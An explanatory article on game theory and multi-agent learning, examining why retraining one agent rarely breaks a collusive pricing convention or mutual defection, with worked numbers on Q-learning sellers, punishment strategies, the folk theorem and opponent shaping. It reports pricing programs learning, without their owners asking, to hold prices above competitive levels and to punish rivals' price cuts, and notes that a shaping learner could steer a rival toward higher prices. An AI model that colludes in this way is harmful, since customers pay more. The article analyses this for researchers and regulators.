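# Why Retraining a Single Agent Often Fails to Break a Collusive or Harmful Convention

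## Conventions among learning agents, and what it means to retrain one of them

A learning agent is a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. When several agents share a market, a network or a game, they adapt to one another, and their joint behaviour often settles into a stable pattern. Such a pattern is a convention if each agent keeps to it because the others do. Many conventions are useful, but some do harm. Retraining one agent often fails to break a harmful convention, largely because the other agents' next moves depend on past play, so a change in the retrained agent's behaviour also changes how they respond to it.

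Suppose two shops sell similar goods on the same website, and each leaves its pricing to a program that sees what both shops charged last time, picks a price, records the profit and adjusts. After many rounds, both programs charge well above the competitive price, though neither owner asked for this and the programs exchange no messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) regularly got this outcome from simple learning programs in a simulated market. The usual explanation, which Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* gives for general readers, is that each program has learned to answer a price cut with one of its own. Now suppose one owner, perhaps under pressure from a competition authority, clears its program's memory and retrains it from scratch, while the rival's program stays in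 place.

Nobody knows how many real sellers are in this position. About 27% of companies that sell repricing software say their algorithms learn by themselves, according to *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), but Calvano and colleagues concede that little is known about the software that firms actually use.

The reformed agent is the program that is retrained, reset or put under a new rule, and the incumbents are those left unchanged. The aim is an escape, a lasting move of the whole group out of the harmful convention. If the reformed shop charges the competitive price but its rival doesn't, the group has not yet escaped.

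It matters who bears the harm. Collusive high prices hurt customers, who are outside the group, and benefit the sellers, so ending the collusion makes every seller worse off. Other conventions hurt the members themselves. In mutual defection, each agent refuses to cooperate because the others refuse. All of them would gain if they switched together, but the first to switch does worse. A convention can also become harmful later. *When Cooperation Must Change* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of web caches (servers that keep copies of files close to users) that have learned to divide the work, so that one leaves out a file because its neighbour stores it. If a new rule forbids sharing that class of file across an administrative boundary, the caches have to unlearn a habit that used to serve everyone.

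### The vocabulary of repeated games

In economics, a game is any situation in which what one party earns also depends on what the others do. Two sellers who set prices once play a one-shot game. If they set prices every period and can see the earlier prices, they play a repeated game, and a single round is called the stage game.

A strategy specifies an action for every history the agent might face, including histories that never occur. "Always charge 1.80" is a strategy. So is "charge 1.80 if the other seller did so last time, and 1.47 otherwise", which is a conditional strategy because the next action depends on past play. A pair of sellers following the first strategy and a pair following the second both charge 1.80 every period, so an observer can't tell the pairs apart by their prices. The strategies differ only in what would happen after a price cut. Researchers therefore use forced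 deviations, in which they override one agent's price for a period and observe how the other responds.

A best response is the strategy that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's strategy is a best response to the others', so no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025), each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the lone cooperator gets −3. Defecting gives a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of the one-shot game, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. Pricing has the same structure, with charging a high price as cooperation and undercutting as defection.

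Repetition changes the calculation, because an action today can bring a response tomorrow. An agent weighs future profit by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies profit once for every period of delay, so a higher δ means a more patient agent. With δ = 0.95, a profit ten periods away is worth about 60% of the same profit today, and a steady profit of 1 per period forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

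Patience alone doesn't sustain a high price. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that charging a high price unconditionally is not a Nash equilibrium unless that price is already an equilibrium of the one-shot game, because the best response to a seller who will charge 1.80 whatever happens is to undercut it every time. It also shows that a conditional strategy called grim trigger can support the high price if the sellers are patient enough. A grim-trigger seller keeps its price high until anyone deviates, then charges the one-shot equilibrium price forever.

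A threat like that also has to be credible. Nash equilibrium requires strategies to be best responses only along the path that play actually takes, so an absurd threat can sustain an equilibrium as long as nobody provokes it. Subgame perfection requires strategies to be best responses to each other after every possible history, including those that only a deviation could produce. Grim trigger meets this stricter standard, because a seller whose rival will charge the one-shot equilibrium price forever can do no better than charge it too. A threat to sell below cost forever does not, since the seller would do better to drop it. This matters for retraining because a reformed agent's first unfamiliar price puts the group into a history that the convention never reaches, and what follows depends on parts of the incumbents' strategies that ordinary play doesn't use.

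### How a pricing program learns

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker in an unchanging environment. The program keeps a table with a row for each state, or situation, it could be in and a column for each action it could take. Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the total discounted profit from taking that action in that state and choosing as well as possible afterwards. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last period. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

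Every period the program goes through the same four steps.

1. It finds the row for last period's two prices.
2. It picks a price. Usually this is the one with the highest Q-value in the row, the "greedy" choice, but with probability ε the program picks at random, in order to learn about prices that have looked poor so far.
3. It observes its profit and the new pair of prices, which is the next state.
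4. It corrects the single cell it has just used.

The correction follows this rule:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a the price chosen, π the profit earned, s′ the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) the highest value in the row for s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new observation shifts the old estimate. Suppose a cell holds 6.00, the seller earns 0.32, and the best value in the next row is also 6.00. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new entry is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 5.70), or about 6.003. Learning is slow, and each update changes only one cell.

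Random choice fades as training goes on. Calvano and colleagues set ε = e^(−βt), where t counts periods, and in their main experiment β is 4 × 10⁻⁶. That makes 37% of choices random after 250,000 periods and less than 2% after a million. They treat a program as finished when its greedy choice in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Researchers often switch learning off at that point, which freezes the policy. By then the program has tried each cell about 20 times through random exploration, mostly early in training when its rival was also choosing largely at random, and its estimates for unusual situations rest on that experience.

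The choice of state makes conditional strategies possible. Because the row depends on the rival's last price, the greedy price can too. Without memory, there is only one row, so the program cannot respond to a price cut. In that version of the experiment, Calvano and colleagues found only modest gains over competition.

### Why a second learner is a moving target

Under suitable conditions, a single Q-learner finds the best policy if its environment is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state keeps having the same consequences, at least on average. In a market, those consequences also depend on the other seller. A Q-learner usually treats its rival as part of the environment, so that environment changes whenever the rival updates its own table. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), on multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), explains that when agent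 A updates its policy, agent B's best response changes, so B must adapt, and the right action for B in the same state varies over time. No general theorem establishes where two such learners will end up, or that they will settle at all. In practice they mostly do settle, and researchers check afterwards whether the result is an equilibrium.

The outcome of retraining depends heavily on whether the incumbents are frozen. If they are, the retrained agent again faces a stationary problem, and with enough exploration it can in principle find its best response to them. If they keep learning, its new behaviour changes theirs while it trains.

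Joint training also leaves each program fitted to a particular partner. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that collusion broke down when they tested trained agents outside the setting in which they had learned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, describe the high prices as "a convention a pair keeps", which neither program takes with it when it leaves the pair. They also reject the usual account, held by Calvano and colleagues, that prices stay high because the programs punish price cuts, leaving the deviator worse off than if it had conformed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the prices survive because the programs stopped trying deviations that would have been profitable. The two accounts give different predictions for a reformed agent, since it can find a profitable deviation only if one exists.

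### The standard simulated market

Much of this evidence comes from one small model of a market, a duopoly with logit demand. According to *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), it has become the standard benchmark in research on algorithmic collusion. Two sellers set prices at the same moment. Customers lean towards the cheaper product, but not all of them move at once, and some buy nothing. Seller i's share of the potential customers is

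q_i = e^((a − p_i)/μ) / [e^((a − p_1)/μ) + e^((a − p_2)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

and its profit is (p_i − c) · q_i. The last term in the denominator stands for the outside good, the option of not buying. Without it customers could never leave, and the best price for a cartel would be infinite.

| Feature | Value in the baseline |
|---|---|
| Product quality, a | 2 |
| Cost per unit, c | 1 |
| Differentiation between products, μ (lower means customers switch more readily) | 0.25 |
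| Outside good, a₀ | 0 |
| Possible prices | 15, evenly spaced from 1.43 to 1.97 |
| Competitive price (Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game) | about 1.47 |
| Monopoly price (highest joint profit) | about 1.92 |
| Discount factor, δ | 0.95 |

Under the formula, raising the price from the competitive to the monopoly level increases the share of potential customers who buy nothing from about 6% to 27%. The share each seller serves falls from about 47% to about 36%.

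Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive. Researchers use two scales to measure how far above the competitive level a market has settled. The profit gain, which Calvano and colleagues write as Δ, is (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit). The collusion index of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso applies the same formula to prices. It equals (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473), where 1.473 is the competitive price and 1.925 is the monopoly price. Both scales equal 0 at competition and 1 at monopoly, and can fall slightly below 0.

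The two scales give quite different numbers for the same market. If both sellers charge 1.775, the collusion index is 0.67 but the profit gain is about 0.87, because profit changes little with price near the monopoly price. So the average profit gain of 0.85 in Calvano and colleagues' simulations and the average index of 0.67 in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's replication correspond to roughly the same degree of collusion.

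The model is far from real retail conditions. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle. At one price change every five minutes, that is about eight years, so firms would presumably train such programs in simulation before using them with customers.

### What "retraining" can mean

The word covers at least three interventions, and evidence about one of them doesn't automatically carry over to another.

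The first is relearning, in which the owner clears the table or restarts exploration but keeps the objective, the seller's own discounted profit. This adds no incentive to charge less. If the incumbents' strategies make the high price the agent's best response, successful training will lead it back to that price. When Calvano and colleagues gave converged programs new partners and let them all keep learning, the profit gain fell sharply, then recovered much of the loss.

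An agent under an imposed rule, such as always charging the competitive price or always cooperating, no longer learns. It can't return to the old convention, so the outcome depends on how the other agents respond. When Grondin and colleagues permanently fixed the price of one of two converged sellers just above the competitive level, the other seller cut its own price by too little and lost most of its market share. A weaker intervention keeps the learned policy but filters out forbidden actions as they occur. Wu and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had learned to get through a narrow passage by having one wait while another went through. The filter cut the worst-case probability of the forbidden pattern from 0.755 to 0.341, but the underlying policy kept selecting the blocked moves, the robots got stuck near the passage, and the team's reward fell from 47.5 to 29.6.

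The owner can also replace the agent with a different algorithm, one that explores differently or uses other information. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, paired sellers built on a large language model with Q-learning sellers, and these mixed pairs set prices much closer to the competitive level than pairs of language models did. They think the Q-learners could not interpret the language models' pricing signals. Whether a swap helps will depend on the new algorithm, though, because one that is better at working out its rival's strategy may also be better at reaching a shared high price.

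### Ways for the remedy to fail

The reformed agent may drift back to its old behaviour after it tries a low price or a cooperative move and learns that the incumbents' responses make this unprofitable. Relearning is the most vulnerable to this drift, because the agent is still pursuing the reward that led it into the convention.

A retrained agent may keep following its new rule at a loss. In the payoffs above, an agent made to cooperate among defectors gets −3 a round instead of −2, while a partner who keeps defecting against it goes from −2 to 0. Economists call the partner's gain exploitation. A seller made to price competitively, by contrast, does well as long as its rival's price stays high. Its loss begins when the rival lowers its price too and both earn the competitive profit. Customers then gain, which was the purpose of the reform, but the seller's owner now has a reason to lift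 the rule.

Alternatively, the reformed agent may keep its new behaviour while the incumbents adjust until the harm has more or less returned. Wu and colleagues point out that roles, rather than the particular agents filling them, define a convention, so erasing what one pair of caches learned may leave other caches reproducing the same arrangement. A market with several sellers could behave similarly. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 56% among four Q-learners, which suggests that three colluding sellers might carry on without a fourth, although none of their four was a reformed agent set to price low.

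When every agent keeps learning, drift and recovery can happen at the same time. Telling them apart requires the full sequence of prices after the intervention, not just the final price, and a record of which agent moved first.

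## The best-response argument, with worked numbers

The case is simplest to analyse when the incumbents are frozen and only the reformed agent learns. The incumbents' responses to past play are then part of its environment, so choosing its behaviour is a single-agent problem.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out the formal version. If all the other players in a game keep fixed strategies that depend only on the current state, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process, the kind of stationary problem Q-learning was built for. An optimal policy for that process is a best response to the others. The same holds when the others have longer but finite memories, because the contents of those memories can be part of the state. If the reformed agent can't observe those contents, it has to infer them from behaviour, which makes the problem harder.

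Some training methods rely on this reduction. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes one that fixes the opponents, treats their behaviour as part of the environment and solves the resulting problem.

In the standard simulated market, a frozen rival amounts to a list of 225 prices, one for each pair of prices the sellers could have charged last period. The reformed agent must choose one of its own 15 prices in each of those 225 situations. For any choice, the list gives the rival's price, the demand formula gives the profit, and the two new prices determine the next situation. A computer can solve this problem exactly, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do, while an agent retrained by Q-learning approaches the same solution by trial and error.

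If the convention was an equilibrium, the reformed agent's old strategy was a best response to the incumbents' strategies. The incumbents haven't changed, so it still is. Successfully retraining the agent for its own reward therefore brings it back to the old behaviour or to another that earns just as much. More exploration or computing power doesn't help, because it only makes the agent better at finding these behaviours.

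### When keeping a high price pays

Whether a high price is an equilibrium depends on how the profit from a price cut compares with the losses that follow. The oldest worked-out case is grim trigger, in which a price cut causes permanent reversion to the competitive price. The idea comes from Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, restate his result that reversion can sustain any outcome every player prefers to a one-shot equilibrium, provided the players are patient enough.

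Let M be a seller's profit per period when both charge the monopoly price, N its profit when both charge the competitive price, and D its profit in the one period when it undercuts a rival that is still charging the monopoly price. Conforming forever is worth

M + δM + δ²M + … = M / (1 − δ)

and deviating is worth

D + δN / (1 − δ).

Only this one deviation needs checking. Once the rival has reverted, the deviator can do no better than charge the competitive price too. Conforming is at least as good when M/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ), which rearranges to

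δ ≥ (D − M) / (D − N).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. Sellers less patient than that will undercut.

The demand formula supplies the numbers, here ignoring the restriction to 15 prices. Profits are per potential customer.

- When both sellers charge 1.925, each serves 36.5% of customers at a margin of 0.925, so M = 0.3375.
- When both charge 1.473, each serves 47.1% at a margin of 0.473, so N = 0.2229.
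- Against a rival at 1.925, the most profitable price for a single period is about 1.66. The undercutting seller serves 62.2% of customers at a margin of 0.662, so D = 0.4117.

The critical discount factor is therefore (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues put it at about 40%. At their baseline of δ = 0.95, conforming is worth 0.3375 / 0.05 = 6.75, while deviating is worth 0.412 + 0.95 × 0.223 / 0.05, or about 4.65. The price cut earns an extra 0.074 once and then costs 0.115 in every later period, so the owner is worse off by the end of the second period.

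Sellers with δ below 0.39 can still use permanent reversion to hold a price below the monopoly level. At δ = 0.2, it supports about 1.73, more than halfway from the competitive to the monopoly price. A small rise above the competitive price noticeably increases both sellers' profits, while undercutting it gains a seller very little, so even a weak concern for the future is enough to sustain some collusion.

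The number of sellers matters more. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a set of lecture notes on cartels, derives the same condition for firms that choose quantities instead of prices and face a straight-line demand curve. In that model the critical discount factor rises from 0.53 for two firms to 0.75 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. Each firm's share of the cartel profit shrinks as the group grows, so cheating becomes more tempting.

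### A seller that always charges the competitive price

Suppose a competition authority makes one of the two sellers charge 1.473 in every period, whatever the other does. If the rival stays at 1.925, the reformed seller serves 78% of customers and earns 0.368 per period, 9% more than under collusion, so its owner has no reason to reverse the reform. The rival's profit falls from 0.337 to 0.118.

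If the rival responds by charging 1.473 too, each seller earns 0.223, a third less than before. The reformed seller would still come out ahead if the rival reacted slowly enough, but at δ = 0.95 the rival would have to take at least 31 periods.

Customers gain at each step. Their consumer surplus is the difference between what a purchase is worth to them and what they pay for it, and in this model it equals μ times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the demand formula. It is 0.33 per potential customer when both sellers charge the monopoly price, 0.59 when only one charges the competitive price, and 0.72 when both do. One reformed seller therefore provides about two-thirds of the possible gain even if its rival never moves, and the rival provides the rest if it "punishes" the reformed seller by cutting its own price. Customers gain 0.39 in total, which is more than the 0.23 that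 the two sellers lose between them.

So this reform fails only if the operator gives up on it or retrains the agent to its old behaviour. The owner can recover 0.115 per period by lifting the rule, if the rival raises its price again. An authority that wants the reform to last therefore has to keep the rule in force after it starts to reduce the owner's profit.

Removing the rival's response would change the owner's incentives, but that requires changing the rival's program, which an owner who retrains only its own cannot do. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) try to remove the response by changing every seller's program at once. They reduce a program's reward whenever it behaves differently after a rival's defection than after cooperation. This penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and they note that two sellers could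 avoid it by both always charging the monopoly price. They therefore also trained the programs on invented experiences in which a price cut went unanswered. With both measures, the profit gain in the two-seller market fell from 0.88 to about 0.003.

### Forgiving punishments and harsher ones

If a frozen incumbent used permanent reversion, retraining the other agent would end the collusion, which is a problem for the argument so far. After a single exploratory price cut by the reformed agent, the incumbent would charge the competitive price from then on, and the reformed agent's best response would be to do the same.

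Sellers that learn by trial and error are unlikely to settle on such a strategy. Calvano and colleagues never observe it in their simulations, and they explain that random experiments would soon trigger it and trap both sellers in a long price war. A convention that survives training has to tolerate the occasional odd price, so it also lets a retrained agent return to the convention after deviating.

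The pricing rule in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* is a simple example of a forgiving strategy. The program charges the monopoly price if both sellers did so last period. If the other seller deviates, the program charges the competitive price until both sellers have charged it in the same period, then returns to the monopoly price.

Under this rule, the reformed agent faces only two situations in the standard market. When the incumbent is about to charge 1.925, the agent can match it and stay there, or undercut and earn 0.412 once. When the incumbent is about to charge 1.473, the agent can match that, earn 0.223 and restore the high price, or charge something else and prolong the punishment. Matching is best in both situations if δ is at least 0.65. At δ = 0.95, undercutting once and then accepting the punishment is worth 6.72, against 6.75 for never undercutting. This difference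 of only half a percent still leads a well-trained agent back to the old price.

A reset agent has to discover that route for itself. If the incumbent's two prices are both on the 15-price menu, a random choice during the punishment has only a 1 in 15 chance of restoring the high price. Until then, the agent faces a rival that always charges 1.473, which is one reason retraining can look successful for a while.

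Punishments can also be harsher than a return to competition. Dilip Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) showed that the most severe credible punishments that treat all firms alike have two parts, known as the stick and the carrot. In the stick phase, all firms, including the punishers, go through a short and very unprofitable period. They then return to the best price they can sustain, which is the carrot. If any firm deviates during the stick phase, that phase starts again.

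In a one-period stick phase, both sellers charge 1.00, their cost per unit, and earn nothing. Two conditions, both derived in the MIT notes, must hold. First, the extra 0.074 from undercutting the monopoly price can't exceed δ × 0.3375, the discounted profit lost in the stick phase, so δ must be at least 0.22. Second, no seller can gain by refusing the stick. A seller that refuses can earn at most 0.069 while its rival charges 1.00, and then has to go through the stick phase anyway, so accepting it immediately is better if δ is at least 0.20. One period at cost therefore supports the monopoly price among sellers too impatient for permanent reversion to work.

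Abreu's *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988) extended the idea to repeated games in general. Any outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium can also be produced by a simple one, which needs only an initial path and one punishment path per player, or three paths for two sellers. Any deviation by a given player triggers the same punishment, so a seller that cuts its price by one notch is punished as harshly as one that cuts it drastically. A player that deviates from its own punishment restarts it.

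The table compares four incumbents, each facing a reformed seller that always charges 1.473, with δ = 0.95. Conforming would have been worth 6.75.

| Incumbent's rule | Lowest δ at which 1.925 is an equilibrium | Reformed seller's profit per period | Total discounted profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge 1.925 | none | 0.368 | 7.36 |
| Charge 1.473 forever after a deviation | 0.39 | 0.368 once, then 0.223 | 4.60 |
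| Charge 1.473 until both have done so, then return | 0.65 | 0.368 and 0.223 in turn | 5.95 |
| Charge 1.00 until both have done so, then return | 0.22 | 0.368 once, then 0.061 | 1.53 |

The reformed seller loses more than three-quarters of its profit against the last rule, because it never charges 1.00 and so never completes its punishment. The incumbent sells at cost forever and earns nothing.

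Such a threat is credible only if the players would carry it out. Stick and carrot meets this condition because a player who shirks the punishment delays the reward that follows. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) sets a stricter test. If punishing one player also hurts the others, they may all prefer to call it off, and a punishment they would negotiate away does not deter.

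These objections are weaker against a frozen program, which follows its table whether or not that is in its interest. The reformed agent's best response depends on whether the incumbent's program will carry out the threat, not on whether the threat is credible. Credibility can still matter, though, because the incumbent's owner may not tolerate a program that sells at cost forever.

### Conventions that harm their own members

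In the prisoner's dilemma, the reformed agent loses reward by cooperating, even if nobody reacts. With the payoffs given earlier, a lone cooperator gets −3 per round instead of −2. If the incumbent defects whatever happens and δ = 0.95, an agent made to cooperate forever gets a discounted total of −60 instead of −40, and the incumbent gets 0 instead of −40. Training the agent for reward will make it defect again, because defecting is the best response to this incumbent for every δ.

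The result changes if the incumbent defects only because its partner does, since its responses to past play can then help a reform instead of defeating it. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, behaves this way, and two tit-for-tat players can be stuck in mutual defection indefinitely. A reformed agent that starts cooperating with a tit-for-tat player gets −3 in the first round and −1 in every round after that. At δ = 0.95 its total is −22, compared with −40 for continued defection, and cooperating is better whenever δ is above 1/2. Retraining one agent for its own reward should therefore end the mutual defection if the incumbent is a frozen tit-for-tat player and the agent explores enough to find that cooperating twice in a row increases its total reward.

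Many harmful conventions have a different structure, in which members would benefit from switching, but only if enough others switch too. Suppose 100 software agents exchange messages in randomly chosen pairs. Each agent in a pair gets 1 if both use the old message format, 2 if both use a better one, and 0 if their formats don't match. If a share x of an agent's potential partners use the new format, its expected payoff is 2x from using the new format and 1 − x from using the old one. Switching is therefore better when 2x > 1 − x, which means more than a third of the other agents, or at least 34 of the 99, must already have switched. An agent that switches alone gets 0 per exchange instead of 1, so if it trains for reward, it will switch back.

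For other payoffs, let a be the payoff when both agents use the old format and b the payoff when both use the new one. When they differ, the agent with the old format gets c and the agent with the new format gets d. The share that must have switched is

x* = (a − d) / [(a − d) + (b − c)].

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 1/3. If the agent with the new format loses 2 points in a failed exchange instead of nothing, so that d = −2, the threshold rises to 3/5. If agents that adopt the new format can still read the old one and so lose nothing by switching, then d = 1 and the threshold is zero. This suggests either making the reformed agent compatible with the old convention or reforming a large enough block together, here 35 agents, so that each member finds 34 others already using the new format.

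The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because defecting against unconditional cooperators pays more however many of them there are.

The philosopher David Lewis wrote *Convention* (1969), the classic account of the subject, with coordination problems like the message formats in mind. He says the members of a group follow a convention when each prefers to conform as long as the others do, and also wants the others to conform. Mutual defection fails the second condition because each defector would prefer that its partner cooperate. A shared high price among sellers meets the first condition only if their strategies are conditional.

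### Why reward doesn't select the better equilibrium

The folk theorem gives a reason to doubt that retraining will gradually improve matters, even though each agent seeks higher reward and some conventions give everyone more reward than others. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that, for two sufficiently patient players, every outcome that gives each player more than the worst its opponent can force on it is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition, which ensures that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment.

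The range of equilibria is wide. In the standard market, the lowest of the 15 prices is 1.43, and a rival that always charges it can hold a seller's profit to about 0.204 per period. Patient sellers can sustain any achievable pair of profits above that level in equilibrium, from slightly below competitive profits to full monopoly profits. In the prisoner's dilemma, constant mutual defection is an equilibrium, and so is cooperation backed by grim trigger once δ reaches 1/2. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example with the same threshold, below which constant defection is the only equilibrium.

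In each of these equilibria, an agent's best response to the other players is to keep playing its equilibrium strategy. Suppose we retrain one agent in two different groups, using the same training procedure and reward function. If its partner always defects, it learns to defect and gets −2 per round. If its partner is a grim-trigger player that is still cooperating, it learns to cooperate and gets −1. The partner's strategy alone accounts for the difference. The agent in the first group can't bring about mutual cooperation by itself, so it never receives the reward for that outcome and training can't reinforce it.

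For colluding sellers, by contrast, the equilibrium that is best for customers is among the worst for the sellers, so even a method that did pick out the sellers' highest-paying equilibrium would pick the wrong one.

### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the convention is an equilibrium, or close enough to one that training won't find anything better. The standard test, a single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy, covers only one of the many deviations a retrained agent could discover. If the incumbents punish too briefly, or in a pattern the agent can anticipate, it may learn to undercut them at the right moments and never return to the old strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that simulated Q-learning sellers have this weakness.

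It also requires monitoring, because the incumbents have to notice a deviation before they can respond to it. Online sellers can often see each other's prices, but private discounts and negotiated contracts are harder to observe. A seller that can only infer a rival's price from its own sales will sometimes mistake a bad week for a price cut and punish a rival that did nothing, which makes the arrangement less profitable to keep. According to Sivachandran and Paleja, though, earlier simulations found that noise weakened collusion only modestly, and in their own tests with sellers that choose quantities, it reduced collusion without removing it.

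At an interest rate of 10% a year, a seller that reprices weekly has a discount factor (δ) of about 0.998, far above every threshold in the table. But in a learning program, the programmer chooses δ. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16% as δ dropped to 0.35, and they note that the coarse price menu could account for about 12 of those 16 points. The decline began at values of δ well above the theoretical threshold of 0.39, so learners seem to need more patience than the theory requires.

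An owner or regulator could try to reform an agent by retraining it with δ = 0, so that it cares only about the current period and undercuts whenever its rival's price is high. Against the forgiving rule above, it would earn 0.412 and 0.223 in alternate periods, on average only 6% less than under collusion.

The argument from patience also assumes that the relationship has no known end. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, defection in the last round can't be punished, so both players defect in it. Because that defection is certain, it can't serve as a punishment for defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this reasoning can fail in a long enough game if there is a small chance that a player is "irrational", meaning committed to some other strategy.

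Finally, the argument requires the incumbents' strategies to stay fixed. If the incumbents keep learning, the reformed agent's problem is no longer stationary, and an incumbent may abandon its old strategy if another now earns more. In the third row of the table, the incumbent that keeps returning to a price of 1.925 alternates between profits of 0.118 and 0.223, an average of 0.17. It could earn 0.223 in every period by matching the reformed seller's price.

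## Theory of groups that keep learning: when one agent can move the others

Incumbents that keep learning are harder for the reformed agent to adapt to because their behavior keeps changing. But the reformed agent can also influence what they learn, and so its own later reward, by sticking to a course that earns it less now. It can't do this when the incumbents are frozen.

Economists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses its best response. Suppose both sellers in the standard market charge the competitive price of 1.473, and one raises its price to 1.64 and keeps it there. Its profit first falls from 0.223 to 0.201 per period. The rival's best response to 1.64 is about 1.545, and once the rival has learned this, the leader earns 0.237 and the rival 0.295. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, the increase is profitable overall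 for the leader if the rival adjusts within nine periods. No other fixed price would earn the leader more once the rival has adjusted. Customer surplus falls from 0.72 to 0.61 per potential customer.

Ordinary training doesn't find this move, because it judges each price by what it earns against the rival's current behaviour.

### Shaping what the other agent learns

Opponent shaping is a family of training methods that take the other agent's learning into account. It starts with LOLA, the method that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ₁ stand for the adjustable numbers, or parameters, that determine the reformed agent's policy, and θ₂ for the incumbent's. V₁ and V₂ are their total discounted rewards, and both depend on θ₁ and θ₂. In ordinary retraining, which this literature calls naive learning, the agent takes a small step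 in whichever direction raises V₁ fastest, treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step it expects the incumbent to take next. Each update goes like this:

1. The agent computes the ordinary step for its own parameters.
2. It predicts the incumbent's next step, assuming that the incumbent is a naive learner.
3. It works out how a small change in its own policy would alter that predicted step, and how much the alteration would be worth to it.
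4. It adds this amount to the ordinary step.

As a formula, the change in θ₁ is

η₁ ∇₁V₁ + η₁η₂ (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where η₁ and η₂ are the two agents' step sizes and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The first term is ordinary retraining. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the reformed agent gains when the incumbent's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the reformed agent's policy changes what the incumbent has reason to learn.

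A simple prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs shows what the second term does. Suppose the incumbent cooperates in a share y of rounds. The reformed agent defects after the incumbent defects, and cooperates with probability r after the incumbent cooperates. Averaged over many rounds, the incumbent gets −2 + y(2r − 1) and the reformed agent gets −2 + y(2 − r). The ordinary slope of the reformed agent's payoff in r is −y, because with y fixed, cooperating only lowers its own payoff. Ordinary training therefore pushes r to zero, and then the incumbent has no reason to cooperate.

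The shaping term adds η₂ × (2 − r) × 2 to the slope. When r, y and η₂ are all 0.1, it adds 0.38 to an ordinary slope of −0.1, so r rises. Once r passes 1/2, the incumbent earns more by cooperating more, so y starts to rise too.

Three limits follow from the same arithmetic. If the incumbent is frozen, η₂ is zero, so the shaping term is zero and LOLA becomes ordinary retraining. The term is also zero if the reformed agent can only choose a fixed rate of cooperation, because the incumbent gains one point by defecting whatever that rate is. So in this game an agent can steer the incumbent toward cooperation only with a conditional strategy. LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. At r = 1/2 the shaping term is 0.3, so once the incumbent cooperates in more than 30% of rounds, the payoff lost by reciprocating outweighs it and r falls again, even though keeping r high would earn more in the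 long run.

In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, each agent's policy was five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Two naive learners each ended at −1.99 per round, almost complete mutual defection. Two LOLA agents each got −1.04, close to full cooperation, and most had learned tit for tat.

The pairing of a LOLA agent with a naive learner matters most for retraining, since only one agent has the new method. The LOLA agent got −1.28 and its naive partner −1.54. Both did much better than two naive learners, so one agent can lead another out of defection and benefit from doing so. But both agents were still learning, so the result doesn't show that LOLA can change the behavior of an established agent that has nearly stopped learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024)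 comes closer to showing an escape. When an agent that always defects trains with a shaping objective against naive learners, the updates push it out of pure defection.

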